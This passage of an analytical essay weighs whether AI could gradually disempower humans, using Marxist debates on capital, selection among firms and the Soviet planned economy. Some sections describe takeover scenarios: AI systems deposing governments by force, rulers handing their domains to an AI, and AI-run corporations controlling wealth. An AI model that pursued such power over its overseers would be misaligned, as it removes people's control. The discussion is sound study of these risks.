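Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson's post with the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its predecessors collected customs from about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in what these bodies collected, and they could spend the money. The authority still carries the king's name, but he has almost no say in what it takes or where the money goes. AI systems might likewise collect income in their owners' names.

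Kulveit thinks the heads of large institutions are often closer to servants than masters even now. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, its politicians may end up approving decisions they did nothing to shape. If the systems serve the president personally, he becomes something like a dictator. Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to fight that, so he assumes the systems will serve the institution. The president would then be in the position of Weber's minister, with AI systems in place of the trained officials.

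Davidson asks what would make AI systems loyal to the state rather than to the people running it, and why those people wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. He adds that a system loyal to the state's official aims ought to protect the public, since that is one of those aims.

The British monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power that once came with it. But that power went to other people, Parliament and its ministers, who wanted it. The king is therefore like a shipping family that receives dividends but has no say in the business. His case gives little support to the prediction that nobody will have a say.

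Another commenter objects that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II tried again and was deposed. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. British kings peacefully gave up most of their remaining power only after that. On this reading, the parallel would be AI systems overthrowing some governments by force while others surrendered, which is much closer to older warnings about an AI takeover.

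The same commenter accepts that persuasion played a part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and French courtiers read Voltaire even though he attacked people like them. If AI systems wrote most of what leaders read, they might similarly talk leaders out of power. The commenter thinks this is less likely, because the court had few equally witty writers on its side, whereas with AI even a group that paid for 1 per cent of the content might produce defences of human rule as entertaining as any attack on it.

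### A hundred good years

Leaders might also give up control knowingly. In a comment on Davidson's post, another of the paper's co-authors imagines someone who agrees to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let his AI do as it pleases with his domain. Each person who accepts such a deal makes it harder for the rest to refuse, because even a ruler who cares about the distant future has to survive the next decade against rivals who don't care about it.

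Davidson replies that the story assumes misaligned AI, since otherwise the ruler could leave his domain to a system that represented his interests. The co-author denies this, but says the "true objection" is that safe AI may perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competition stops people from using alignment methods they already have.

That reduces the disagreement considerably. Davidson's guess applies to a world where alignment is solved, while the co-author is worried about a world where a solution exists but anyone who used it would fall behind competitors. Davidson accepts that competition could push people to hand control to misaligned AI. How strongly it pushes those at the top depends on how much of a disadvantage safe AI would be. A dominant shipping line could probably bear a safe system that raised its costs by 2 per cent, but perhaps even the largest line couldn't bear one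 that did only half the work.

### What happened to the landed aristocrats

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), which compares human owners in an AI economy to landed aristocrats before the industrial revolution. The aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital of their day, in the form of land. Within a century or two, they had become minor figures in the industrial economy, peacefully in many countries. If owning capital were enough to keep power, they should have dominated that economy.

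Millidge gives several reasons. The aristocrats owned farmland, and the new fortunes came from factories and railways. They would have struggled to spread their money across the whole economy, because much of the growth came from small firms that needed little outside capital. Even those who bought shares would have had little control over the managers. He expects AI to make this lack of control much worse, because AI managers would be faster and better informed than any investor.

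He also argues that owners lose ground whenever some of the gains from growth go to newcomers. Suppose human owners begin with all the capital in an economy that doubles every few years, and newcomers get a tenth of the gains on the owners' capital. After one doubling, every £100 has become £200, of which the owners hold £190, or 95 per cent. Their share then shrinks by the same proportion each time:

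owners' share after *n* doublings = 0.95ⁿ

The owners' share falls below half at the fourteenth doubling, when they are about 8,000 times as rich as when they started. The speed of the decline depends on how much of the gains goes to newcomers. If newcomers get 1 per cent, which is Millidge's illustration, the owners keep more than half of all wealth for 138 doublings. Millidge thinks newcomers have actually taken more than half of the gains. If they take exactly half, the owners' share drops to 42 per cent after three doublings.

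In the industrial revolution, aristocrats lost ground to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose ground this way, the gains would have to go to AI systems that could own property or otherwise control wealth for themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers how AI-run corporations might come to control a large part of the economy, so the possibility isn't far-fetched, but lawmakers could refuse to allow it. The aristocrats also had no industrialists working loyally for them, whereas owners with aligned AI would have the equivalent and could enter each new industry about as fast as anyone else.

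Millidge's remedy is to avoid creating AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. He doesn't expect human owners to be miserable if such systems are created anyway, since a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago.

### Whether people would go along with it

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes disempowerment worse. People act on what they expect AI to do, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Serious conflict could therefore break out well before AI could replace anyone. Sailors who think they will lose their jobs in five years may strike now, while the ships still need them.

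Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as governments come to need fewer people and AI helps the police predict unrest. They and Jedlička could both be right about different periods, since people have the most leverage before AI replaces them and the least afterwards. Jedlička doesn't show that early resistance would succeed, but he gives a good reason to doubt a smooth, uninterrupted decline.

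*How to Count AIs* offers a simpler reassurance, that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. This helps only if the people they elect can use the power to regulate. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. A government elected to change those systems would be as dependent on them as the welfare minister whose claims staff had retired.

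### Capital as an artificial intelligence

Some writers think capital already behaves like an artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Land describes capitalism as a process in which growth drives further growth and human purposes are incidental. In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Carissimo and Korecki (2024) quote his remark that "Growth is its essence" and try to state the idea mathematically.

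They borrow their model from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns to choose actions that bring it reward. In the model, every unit of capital lets whoever controls it observe part of the world and act on it. An agent, which can be a person, a company or an AI system, controls some of these units and tries to get as many more as possible. Counting from the present, it maximises

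r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the capital gained in period *t*, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that shows how much the agent cares about later gains. If γ is 0.5 and a period is a year, a pound gained two years from now counts as 25p today. Carissimo and Korecki claim that capital is artificially intelligent only insofar as its agents choose by this sort of calculation. An owner who keeps the island ferry running out of conscience makes it less so.

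The model assumes that agents pursue accumulation, so it doesn't establish that anyone has to. Each agent tries to increase only its own holdings, so the model doesn't show that capital as a whole has a goal either. In the model as written, gains are never negative, so the total can't fall, and no rule takes capital away from an agent that stops pursuing it. The model therefore leaves out bankruptcy, which is how competition compelled the owner in Marx's example to adopt his rival's method. Carissimo and Korecki leave testing the model against historical crises to later work.

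## Whether "capital needs it" explains anything

Marxists sometimes explain a practice by saying that capital needs it. They may say that schools make children docile because capitalism needs docile workers. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, complains in *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, published in the London Review of Books, that sociologists often assert such claims without argument.

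These are functional explanations, which explain why something exists or persists by its beneficial effects. Predictions about AI can take the same form, such as the claim that companies will remove people from their decisions because accumulation requires it. A later benefit can't cause what came before it, so something else has to connect the two.

### Cohen's defence

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) that Marx's theory of history depended on functional explanations and that good ones were possible. *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer 1986) reprints part of that book with a later summary by Cohen and a critical essay by Elster.

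One of Cohen's examples is that shoe factories are large because large factories make shoes more cheaply. The savings come after a factory has grown, so they can't have caused the growth. Cohen answers that the growth depends on a fact that was already true when the factory was small, that a larger one would have lower costs. He supports the explanation with a consequence law, a general rule that X comes about whenever X would have the effect Y. Evidence for the law about factories would be that they grow in industries where size would cut costs and stay small in others.

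Cohen applies the idea to Marx's productive forces, which are the tools, materials, skills and knowledge that people use in production. Production relations are people's economic powers over those forces. A serf has some control over his labour and his tools, while a wage worker controls all of his labour and none of the tools. Marx held that the forces explain the relations, but also that the relations control how the forces develop. This seems circular. Cohen answers that production relations exist because they promote the productive forces. At any level of technique, some form of ownership would raise productive power further, and that form comes about.

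Cohen allows for delay, since a ruling class has an interest in keeping property relations that no longer help production. But Brenner argues in the same volume that property relations worked against sustained growth for most of the time since settled agriculture began, and that lords and peasants both had good reasons to preserve them. Cohen could reply that nothing better was possible when techniques were so poor. He would then need a way to determine which relations would have been best, and Elster doubts that anyone has one.

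### Elster's conditions

Elster's criticism appeared in Theory and Society's *Volume 11, Issue 4* (1982), with Cohen's reply directly after it, and he developed it in *Making Sense of Marx* (1985). On his account, an effect explains a practice by its benefit to some group only if five conditions hold:

1. The practice produces the effect.
2. The effect is good for the group.
3. The people who carry on the practice don't intend the effect.
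4. The group doesn't recognise the effect, or doesn't know that the practice causes it.
5. The effect keeps the practice going through a chain of causes that passes through the group.

The third and fourth conditions set aside cases that ordinary motives explain. If an owner builds a bigger factory to cut his costs, Elster would say that the owner's plan explains it. Cohen is more permissive and counts this as a functional explanation too.

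Explanations that fail usually fail the fifth condition. Elster's example of a complete feedback loop is social mobility. Suppose a regime prospers because able people from the lower class can rise into the upper one. Prosperity creates more openings at the top. It also makes the regime look legitimate, so ambitious people try to rise individually instead of rebelling, and more of them do rise. A historian could look for evidence of each step.

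Elster finds no such loop in a Marxist explanation of labour-saving inventions. On this account, when wages rise, new inventions tend to save labour because this serves capital by reducing the demand for workers, which holds wages down. But suppose a mill owner who employs 200 of a country's 200,000 spinners finds a machine that replaces half of them. He cuts the national demand for spinners by 0.05 per cent. Any effect on wages is tiny and benefits his rivals as much as him, so it gives him no reason to look for the machine. Such inventions may well benefit employers as a class, but that benefit doesn't lead anyone to invent.

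The mill owner's costs don't easily explain the pattern either. Once he has adjusted to the higher wage by using more of the available machinery, a pound saved on machines is worth as much to him as a pound saved on wages. He might concentrate on saving labour if he expected wages to keep rising. But they may stop rising if the other owners all save labour, and he has no reason to think they are less intelligent than he is. Elster suggests that owners may focus more on labour because its price has recently gone up.

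Both men complain about how Marxists use functional explanations in practice. Cohen says they often treat every action of the state as serving capital. If the state pays welfare benefits or gives trade unions legal immunities, they find an indirect way it helps capital, and they rarely say what would count against the claim. Elster adds that theorists have a lot of leeway if they can choose how far ahead to look for the benefit. Marx's history of the Factory Act of 1844 avoids this problem because it identifies the mill owners who petitioned for stricter rules and what they stood to gain.

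### Knowing that before knowing how

Cohen replied that people can know that one thing explains another before they know how. Someone who has never heard of oxygen can know that a match lit because somebody struck it. A person who knows no genetics may notice that insects regularly become resistant to new pesticides, and rightly conclude that they become resistant because resistance protects them.

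Elster came to accept that this reply was hard to fault in principle, but he warned that a third factor could produce both the practice and the benefit. His example comes from the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that people in the ancient world resigned themselves to their rulers without any manipulation from above. Suppose they did so wherever inequality was severe, because resignation made their lives easier to bear. Rulers also gain most from resignation where inequality is severe. Resignation would then occur whenever it was useful to the rulers, but its usefulness would not explain it.

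More cases can help separate these possibilities. An economist can compare hundreds of industries and check whether factories also grow where size brings no savings. But as Elster points out, the rise of capitalism seems to be the only instance of the law that is supposed to explain it. Cohen's reply therefore works much better for the claim about shoe factories than for the claim about production relations.

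Cohen admitted that he had no good explanation of how productive forces select the relations that suit them. He suggested that the class best able to run production attracts allies from other classes, who also want production to thrive. He left open what moves that class to act and what ensures that it wins.

### Intention, imitation and selection

People can bring about a practice because they foresee its benefit. Cohen cites the historian Christopher Hill, who says the English nobility and gentry rallied to defend the bishops in 1641 because they doubted they could control the state without the church. This explanation is only as good as the evidence about what these people believed and could do together.

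Firms can also copy a practice without understanding its benefit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that businesses can't calculate which action will earn the most, so they imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup on costs. Some copy badly and do better by accident, and other firms then copy what they did.

Selection can work even if nobody plans or copies anything. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only cars still moving are on that road. Their drivers were lucky, though they may look wise. Alchian thought that markets similarly keep profitable firms and remove unprofitable ones, whatever their owners intended.

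He used this to analyse a rise in wages. Suppose every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Higher wages still give a cost advantage to firms that already use less labour per machine, so more of them survive and the average firm in the trade ends up using less labour. This accounts for some of what Marxists attributed to the interest of capital, though it doesn't show that new inventions will save labour.

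In Alchian's example, the benefit is the surviving firm's own profit. Selection among firms favours practices that help the firm that adopts them, even if they harm employers as a class. Marx's mill owners, for example, wore out a workforce that they all needed. The claim that capital needs a practice may therefore be false even when firms that adopt the practice outgrow the rest.

Selection also explains less about each survivor than about the group. Cohen imagines ten communities that are about to collapse because they have no religion. A prophet visits all ten, and only one accepts his teaching, because its people like his looks. The other nine die out. The surviving community converted because of the prophet's looks, not because it needed a religion. But if a later visitor asked why every community in the region had a religion, it would be correct to answer that those without one had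 died out.

A firm may also survive for a long time through luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won equally often. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, so a firm that has lasted a century may not have a better method than those that failed.

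Alchian said less about how a successful method persists within a firm. Sidney Winter criticised him for this and, with Richard Nelson, proposed an answer in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They describe firms as following routines, settled ways of doing things such as setting prices or hiring staff. A firm that expands takes its routines with it, much as an animal passes on its genes, and a firm whose profits fall looks for new routines. Nelson and Winter don't claim that this process finds the best methods. Elster cites their book in arguing against taking the comparison with natural selection too literally.

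### How long displacement takes

Suppose that firms which delegate most of their decisions to AI systems hold 1 per cent of a market, and firms that keep people in charge hold the other 99 per cent. The delegating firms grow by 8 per cent a year and the others by 3 per cent. The ratio of their sales starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.08/1.03 every year, so the two groups are level after *t* years, when

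(1.08/1.03)ᵗ = 99

*t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.08/1.03) ≈ 97

If the delegating firms grow by 50 per cent a year instead, they reach half the market in about 12 years.

| Years | Delegating firms' share if they grow 8% a year | Their share if they grow 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 30% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 95% |
| 50 | 10% | over 99% |
| 97 | 50% | over 99% |

In the slow case, someone looking at the market after twenty years could easily miss the change. The five-percentage-point lead would also have to last for most of a century, through new laws, new managers and many generations of technology. In the fast case, the delegating firms would have to grow to about 130 times their original size in 12 years, though new firms could supply much of that growth.

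No firm has to close in this example. In the fast case, the firms that keep people in charge hold only half the market after 12 years, but they sell about 43 per cent more than when they started. They lose business only if the market can't expand enough for both groups. If total sales could grow by only 3 per cent a year, delegating firms growing by 50 per cent a year would take the whole market in a little over 12 years.

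Imitation could be faster than either kind of growth. If one in twenty of the remaining firms switched to delegating each year, the delegating firms would pass half the market in the fourteenth year, even if they grew no faster than the others.

### How strongly markets select

Selection can favour a practice only if some firms follow it and others don't. Alchian emphasises that a firm has to do better than its actual competitors, not some ideal one, so if every firm keeps people in charge, none of them is at a disadvantage for it. The practice also has to persist as a firm grows, and firms without it have to close, or at least lose ground, before conditions change. Elster thinks there is seldom enough time for this in societies, because the environment usually changes faster than institutions can adapt.

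Blume and Easley (2007) note in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume firms maximise profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Economists have an interest in how well selection works because this assumption would do little harm if markets quickly removed every firm that didn't fit it.

The evidence suggests that markets often don't eliminate high-cost producers quickly. Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that, within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets on average almost twice as much output from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios of more than five to one in China and India. The gaps also tend to persist from year to year. Some of the difference may be measurement error, since researchers often infer output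 from sales, which makes a plant that charges high prices look productive. But gaps this large are hard to reconcile with quick elimination.

Selection appears to be much stronger in some trades. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan studied American retailing in the 1990s and found that nearly all the growth in labour productivity came from more productive new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains. The average shop improved even if no independent grocer changed his methods, much as the cars leaving Chicago ended up on the right road without any driver turning.

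### Firms, AI developers and states

Kulveit and colleagues predict that those who resist AI will be displaced. This describes a mechanism among ordinary businesses, such as shops and translation agencies, because there are thousands of them, they differ in how they use AI, and many close every year. A new agency can also use AI from its first day, without having to change its staff's habits. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing the growth and closure rates of firms that delegate work to AI with those of similar firms without AI.

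Even a positive result would not show how much firms have to delegate to AI. If agencies whose translators check the AI's work keep more customers than agencies with no translators, selection will favour the ones that check.

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI systems. If one of five fails, the cause may be a lawsuit or bad luck, and investors can cover another's losses for years. Selection is therefore weak, but intention and imitation may be strong. An executive who expects customers and investors to leave if a rival releases a better system first may hurry, even if that expectation is wrong. Showing that a cautious developer will be displaced would require evidence that developers have permanently lost customers, funds or staff because they delayed.

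There are even fewer great powers, and they rarely disappear. Weber's princes adopted salaried armies over several centuries in a Europe with many rival rulers, some of whom lost their lands, so selection may have contributed to the change. A modern great power that falls behind can usually copy its rival before it loses its independence, and none has yet been conquered because it kept human commanders. A government that gives AI systems control of its weapons for fear of being overtaken is acting on a forecast. The forecast may be correct, but so far it rests only on war games and reasoning about speed.

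The broadest version of the claim is that an economy run by AI will displace one run by people. Selection can't explain this for the world economy as a whole, which has no rivals. The claim then has to rest on selection among firms and among states, and the evidence for selection is much better for firms.

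## Whether seizing control ends the compulsion, as tested on the Soviet Union

Markets can select among firms only while the firms have separate owners. A state that owned every firm could stop this selection, and the Soviet state came close to owning them all. The Bolsheviks nationalized large-scale industry in 1918. They allowed private trade and small workshops again from 1921, but closed most of them after 1928. The drive to accumulate did not weaken, as it should have if rivalry among owners were its only cause. The government began one of the fastest industrial build-ups in history.

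Binns (1975) argues that accumulation happens under capitalism because owners compete with each other and because workers, who don't control production, can't direct it towards their own consumption. The Soviet state ended competition among owners, but it didn't give workers control, and it still faced rival states.

Some Marxists call the result state capitalism because they think a state that owns the means of production can itself act as a capitalist. Others object that a command economy can't be capitalist because capitalism is a market system. Workers' Liberty's *What was the Stalinist USSR?* (2007) replies that Engels and other classic Marxist writers described forms of state capitalism that were obviously not free markets. This reply shows how those writers used the term, but not what would have happened to a Soviet government that slowed down.

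### Shoes and tanks

Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist whose followers later formed Britain's Socialist Workers Party, answered this question in *The Nature of Stalinist Russia* (1948). He compares the Soviet economy to one enormous factory, in which a tractor plant and the steelworks supplying it were like two departments at Ford. If people wanted more shoes than the shops had, the price might rise, but no capital would flow into shoemaking, because the plan fixed how many shoes to make. The state also set total real wages in advance by deciding how many consumer goods to produce.

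Cliff concludes that pressure from abroad, not anything inside the country, forced the state to invest as much as it did. Soviet goods were too poor to compete abroad, and the state's monopoly of foreign trade kept foreign goods out, so the rivalry was mainly military. A government that fell behind in steel would fall behind in tanks and might lose a war. The state therefore had to hold down consumption and invest, much as competition forces a mill owner to buy the new loom.

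Because this rivalry was military, it changed what the state wanted to produce. A private manufacturer doesn't care whether he makes shoes or cannon if the profit is the same, but a state preparing for war needs the cannon. In Cliff's account, the Soviet Union did pursue useful things instead of profit, as socialists had hoped, but it pursued them as a means of military competition.

International Socialism, a journal in Cliff's tradition, admits that much in Russia doesn't fit Marx's description of capitalism, but argues that the system's dynamic matters more. Cliff identifies who would punish a government for falling behind, and Germany's invasion in 1941 shows that the danger was real. He is less convincing on the speed of the build-up, because the Soviet Union also had hostile neighbours between 1921 and 1928, when it let peasants sell their grain and invested far less.

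### Inside the plant

The Trinidadian writer C. L. R. James and his American allies paid more attention to workers on the factory floor. James, Dunayevskaya and Lee (1950) argue in *The Class Struggle* that capital doesn't depend on any particular owner. If Henry Ford died and left his company to an institution, the workers would still be subject to the same machines, methods and supervisors. The same would be true if state planners took his place.

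In their history of the Soviet factory, workers' control in 1918 gave way to a plan in 1928 that required large quantities of labour "to catch up with capitalism". Piecework spread from 1931. In 1935 the coal miner Aleksei Stakhanov cut many times his quota in one shift, and managers used record-breakers like him to raise the quota for everyone else. During the war, workers met the higher quotas for the same take-home pay. This closely resembles Postone's treadmill, except that a foreman enforced the norm instead of a market.

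Some of their evidence has not held up. They said that about 15 million people were in forced-labour camps, but Soviet records opened decades later show about two and a half million in camps and colonies around 1950, and a similar number in forced settlements.

They also point to foreign rivals to explain why the planners kept up the pressure on workers. They say that if the ratio of machinery to labour in the world economy rises from 5:1 to 6:1, a country with fully centralised capital has to keep pace. Their account of how the pressure reached workers is therefore compatible with Cliff's account of why the government applied it.

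Cliff thinks Soviet workers didn't really sell their labour for wages, because a worker with only one possible employer can't leave for another. James, Dunayevskaya and Lee think workers did have to sell it, and that this alone is enough to produce capitalist accumulation. In practice, the state was less of a single employer than Cliff supposed. Soviet managers competed for workers, and in 1940 the government made it a crime to leave a job without permission, which it would hardly have needed to do if workers had been unable to leave one manager for another.

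In *C.L.R. James on the Russian Question*, James gives another reason for calling the Soviet Union capitalist. He argues that earlier societies produced mainly to meet wants, while capitalism produces to accumulate. A state that builds steelworks to make tanks doesn't clearly fit either description.

In *Critical Theory and the Twentieth Century*, Postone says that states in East and West never gained control of capitalism's dynamic, even when they seemed to after 1945. He thought Soviet planners still counted wealth in labour time. But the planners set many of their most important targets in tonnes, metres and numbers of machines, which in his terms measure material wealth. Labour quotas were one means to these targets. To show that labour time dominated the planners too, he would need to explain what they lost by wasting it.

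### Politics in place of economic laws

In *State Capitalism* (1941), the Frankfurt School economist Friedrich Pollock argued that planning replaced economic compulsion with political command. He based his account mainly on Nazi Germany, where most factories stayed in private hands, so only part of it applies to the Soviet Union. Under planning, he wrote, prices may still rise and fall, but they can't force planners to respond. A bad investment ruins nobody, because the administration can spread the loss over the whole economy. People relate to each other as commanders and commanded, and officials pursue power more than profit.

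Pollock could find no economic law that would stop this system from working. He expected trouble from quarrels within the ruling group and from shortages of materials and skills, which he blamed for many Soviet failures. His colleague Max Horkheimer drew on this analysis but still called the system capitalism. Postone objects that Horkheimer had no good reason to do so, since he defined capitalism by markets and private property and said that both had effectively gone. That is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't address Pollock's claim about who makes the decisions.

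Pollock is closer to Cliff on foreign rivalry than their wording suggests. He thought rulers would have to keep improving their technology while others were arming, because slowing down "might lead to military inferiority and to destruction". But he also saw that an arms race could benefit rulers, because people with comfortable lives and free time might begin to question the regime, and a foreign threat justifies long hours and low consumption. If Cliff is right, Soviet leaders would have been free to make more consumer goods once the threat had passed, whereas Pollock's argument suggests that they might have looked for another threat.

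Leon Trotsky, the exiled Bolshevik leader, called the Soviet Union a degenerated workers' state. In *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936), he argued that state ownership was a gain, but that officials had taken political power from the workers. He traced their power to scarcity. When a shop has too few goods, people queue, and whoever keeps order in the queue can serve himself first. *'State Capitalism'* (Sheppard, 2001) connects this scarcity to military pressure, which forced the country to spend a huge part of its output on arms instead of other goods. Foreign rivalry matters in this account too, but it explains the officials' privileges without making them capitalists.

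Max Shachtman, an American who broke with Trotsky, thought that Soviet officials were a new ruling class, neither capitalist nor socialist. Callinicos points out in *Trotskyism* that Shachtman and the orthodox Trotskyists both assumed that complete state ownership ends capitalism.

The collapse of the Soviet bloc did little to settle the argument. Fifth International's *The crisis of Stalinism and the theory of state capitalism* argues that it confirmed Trotsky's forecast fairly accurately, and criticizes Cliff's followers for claiming that it vindicated them. Trotsky had also warned, more specifically, that officials might turn state property into private property, and many did so in the 1990s. A follower of Cliff can reply that these officials were already capitalists and only changed the legal form of their ownership.

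### Where the output went

The American economist Abram Bergson estimated how the Soviet Union used its national output. The table gives his figures in rounded percentages, all at 1937 prices.

| | 1928 | 1937 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 80 | 53 | 49 |
| Health, education and similar services | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Administration and defence | 3 | 11 | 21 |
| Investment | 13 | 26 | 19 |

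The exact figures depend on which year's prices one uses. Suppose a country makes 80 sacks of grain and 4 machines in 1928, and 80 sacks and 16 machines in 1937. A sack costs 1 rouble in both years, but a machine costs 5 roubles in 1928 and only 2.5 in 1937. In 1928 prices, machines rise from 20 to 50 per cent of output, and total output grows by 60 per cent. In 1937 prices, machines rise from 11 to 33 per cent of output, and total output grows by 33 per cent. The country has shifted towards machines either way, but a historian could honestly report either growth rate.

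Defence spending is even harder to estimate, because the government hid much of it. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet output from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent, mainly because it had underestimated what the weapons cost to make rather than how many there were.

Bergson's figures show that investment's share doubled while defence spending was still fairly low. Cliff's account can explain this, since a country needs steelworks before it can build tanks. But the figures would also fit the explanation that officials wanted bigger industries for their own sake. The change after 1937 is better evidence for military rivalry, because the share of administration and defence nearly doubled and investment's share fell as war approached.

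Consumption's falling share of output doesn't necessarily mean that people consumed less, because total output was growing. Historians still disagree about urban living standards later in the 1930s, but people in the countryside clearly consumed less in 1932–33, when millions starved while the state exported grain.

### What the planners said

Stalin himself gave the reason Cliff cites in February 1931, when he told a meeting of industrial managers, "We are fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries." He said the country had ten years to catch up or be crushed. James, Dunayevskaya and Lee recount that in 1939 his premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that raising total output was no longer enough and that the country had to raise output per person to outstrip capitalism.

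A leader who is demanding sacrifices has reason to talk about invasion whether he expects one or not, so the disagreements among the Soviet leaders are more informative. Nikolai Bukharin also believed that the capitalist powers were hostile, but in 1928 he argued for slower industrialisation that would leave peasants free to trade. He lost the argument and then his position, and was executed in 1938. Foreign rivalry probably made some build-up hard to avoid, but Stalin's victory over Bukharin was a large part of the reason it was so fast and violent.

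### Factories that couldn't fail

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the situation of state firms that could expect a rescue when they lost money. Suppose a shoe factory spends 110 million forints a year and earns 100 million. A private owner could borrow for a while but would eventually have to close. The director of a state factory could expect his ministry to help with a subsidy, a tax reduction, an easy loan or a higher official price. Directors therefore had little reason to economise, and they asked for as many workers, machines and materials as they could get. Because directors everywhere did this, everything was in short supply.

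This supports Cliff and Pollock on one important point, that falling behind other firms didn't threaten a state factory's survival. James, Dunayevskaya and Lee say that by the end of the 1930s each Soviet factory had to make a profit, but that rule has little force if the ministry rescues the factories that break it. Kornai worked mainly on post-war Hungary, though, so his evidence bears only indirectly on Stalin's factories. His evidence also counts against Postone, because a director who kept idle workers on his payroll wasted labour time and seldom suffered for it.

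Kornai's findings are also a problem for Cliff, who thought that without foreign competition the state would divide labour between investment and consumption arbitrarily. Kornai found a steady pressure to invest from inside the system. Officials at every level wanted to expand, because a larger factory or ministry brought them more standing and a failed investment did them little harm. Even the directors of Hungarian shoe factories wanted new ones, though a shortage of shoe factories would not have exposed Hungary to invasion.

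Such an official resembles Marx's innovator, who doubled his output although nobody was underselling him. He wants growth but would probably keep his post without it. Workers and the government faced much harsher compulsion. A worker who missed his quota lost pay, and by 1940 he could face a criminal sentence for coming to work late. A government that fell behind Germany in tanks risked losing the country.

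### Whether the officials ruled

Weber predicted in his 1918 lecture that socialism would bring the dictatorship of the official. He was right that state ownership would leave workers with little protection against their employer. Soviet workers had no independent unions, and strikers risked arrest. Public ownership doesn't necessarily change the work either. Calhoun notes that even when workers take over a firm as a cooperative, they may feel they have only changed bosses if their jobs stay the same.

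Weber was also right about the power of expert knowledge. Factory directors understated what their plants could produce to get easier targets, and planners in Moscow had few ways to check.

But officials didn't rule securely under Stalin. In 1937 and 1938 the police arrested huge numbers of managers and party officials and shot many of them. In 1950 Stalin's government executed Nikolai Voznesensky, who had been in charge of planning. Stalin had much more power over his officials than Weber's minister, who can dismiss his experts but still needs their figures. Stalin still needed someone's figures, and terror gave people a reason to falsify them, but no official could treat his office as a source of independent power. After Stalin's death, officials usually kept their posts and could obstruct reforms they disliked, so Weber's prediction fits the Soviet Union much better in the 1970s than in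 the 1930s.

### Evidence that would separate the theories

If military rivalry drove accumulation, investment and arms spending should have risen and fallen with the danger from abroad, and Soviet leaders should have cited that danger in private as well as in speeches. Historians can check both against government records. Western estimates show investment taking a growing share of Soviet output in the 1960s and 1970s, when nuclear weapons had made an invasion unlikely. This is some evidence against Cliff's view, though the arms race continued.

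Comparing planned economies would also help test these theories. Cliff's theory suggests that countries under less military pressure should have invested less, unless Moscow set their targets. Kornai's account implies that officials in those countries would have wanted to expand anyway. Postone's theory would gain support if planners had insisted on saving labour time even when doing so produced no more steel or tanks. The best test would be a fully planned economy with no foreign rivals, but none has existed.

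### Nationalised AI and a single world project

Suppose a government takes over the five leading AI companies in its country and merges them. They no longer compete for customers, so the head of the merged project can hold back a dangerous system for six months without losing sales to another company. But if a rival state has a project of similar strength, Cliff's argument implies that military competition will bring the pressure back. The project's leaders would then focus less on paying customers and more on codebreaking, cyberattacks and weapons. If no other state is close, the government has considerable freedom to slow down.

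Kornai's work gives a reason to doubt that the project would slow down even without a foreign rival. Its managers might keep asking for more chips and electricity because taxpayers would cover the losses. James, Dunayevskaya and Lee would expect little change for people whose work the systems direct, since those workers would have a new employer but the same supervision. Postone would say much the same of anyone who still had to work for a living.

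Pollock would ask who controls the government that controls the project. He thought a democratic form of state capitalism was possible if institutions prevented officials from using their posts to gain personal power, but he didn't attempt a model of it. Weber worried that nobody outside could supervise a state that also ran industry. That worry would be stronger here, because the officials running the project would have the best AI systems to advise them.

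A single world project would also remove foreign rivals, whereas an agreement between states could do so only while they kept it. Cliff quotes Bukharin's view that a world economy run as one state trust would no longer be capitalist, and would most resemble a slave economy without a slave market. Neither man expected such an economy to come about. James, Dunayevskaya and Lee say only that it would be a new society, "for those who want it".

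Pollock was unsure whether technology would stop advancing once a totalitarian state ruled the whole world. He doubted that such a dictatorship could last long, because it could no longer claim to be protecting people from foreign attack. His view may be too hopeful for a world with advanced AI. He also assumed that full employment would raise living standards, but a government that didn't need workers wouldn't have to employ them.

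None of these writers thought that ending the rivalry between states would by itself free the people under their rule. Officials could still compete for control of the project, and one faction might rush a system into use before another could. But if one person or a united committee were firmly in charge, then unlike the Staffordshire potters, they could stop development by changing their minds, and everyone else would depend on their decisions.

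## Whether capital could outlast human labour

Mill owners, ministers and generals all needed people, and the Soviet government needed workers badly enough to make quitting a crime. In 1858 Marx concluded that capitalism would break down if industry came to need hardly any direct labour. If he was right, an economy run by AI could not stay capitalist for long. Otherwise, competition might continue to constrain people after production had stopped needing them.

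### Marx's notes on machines

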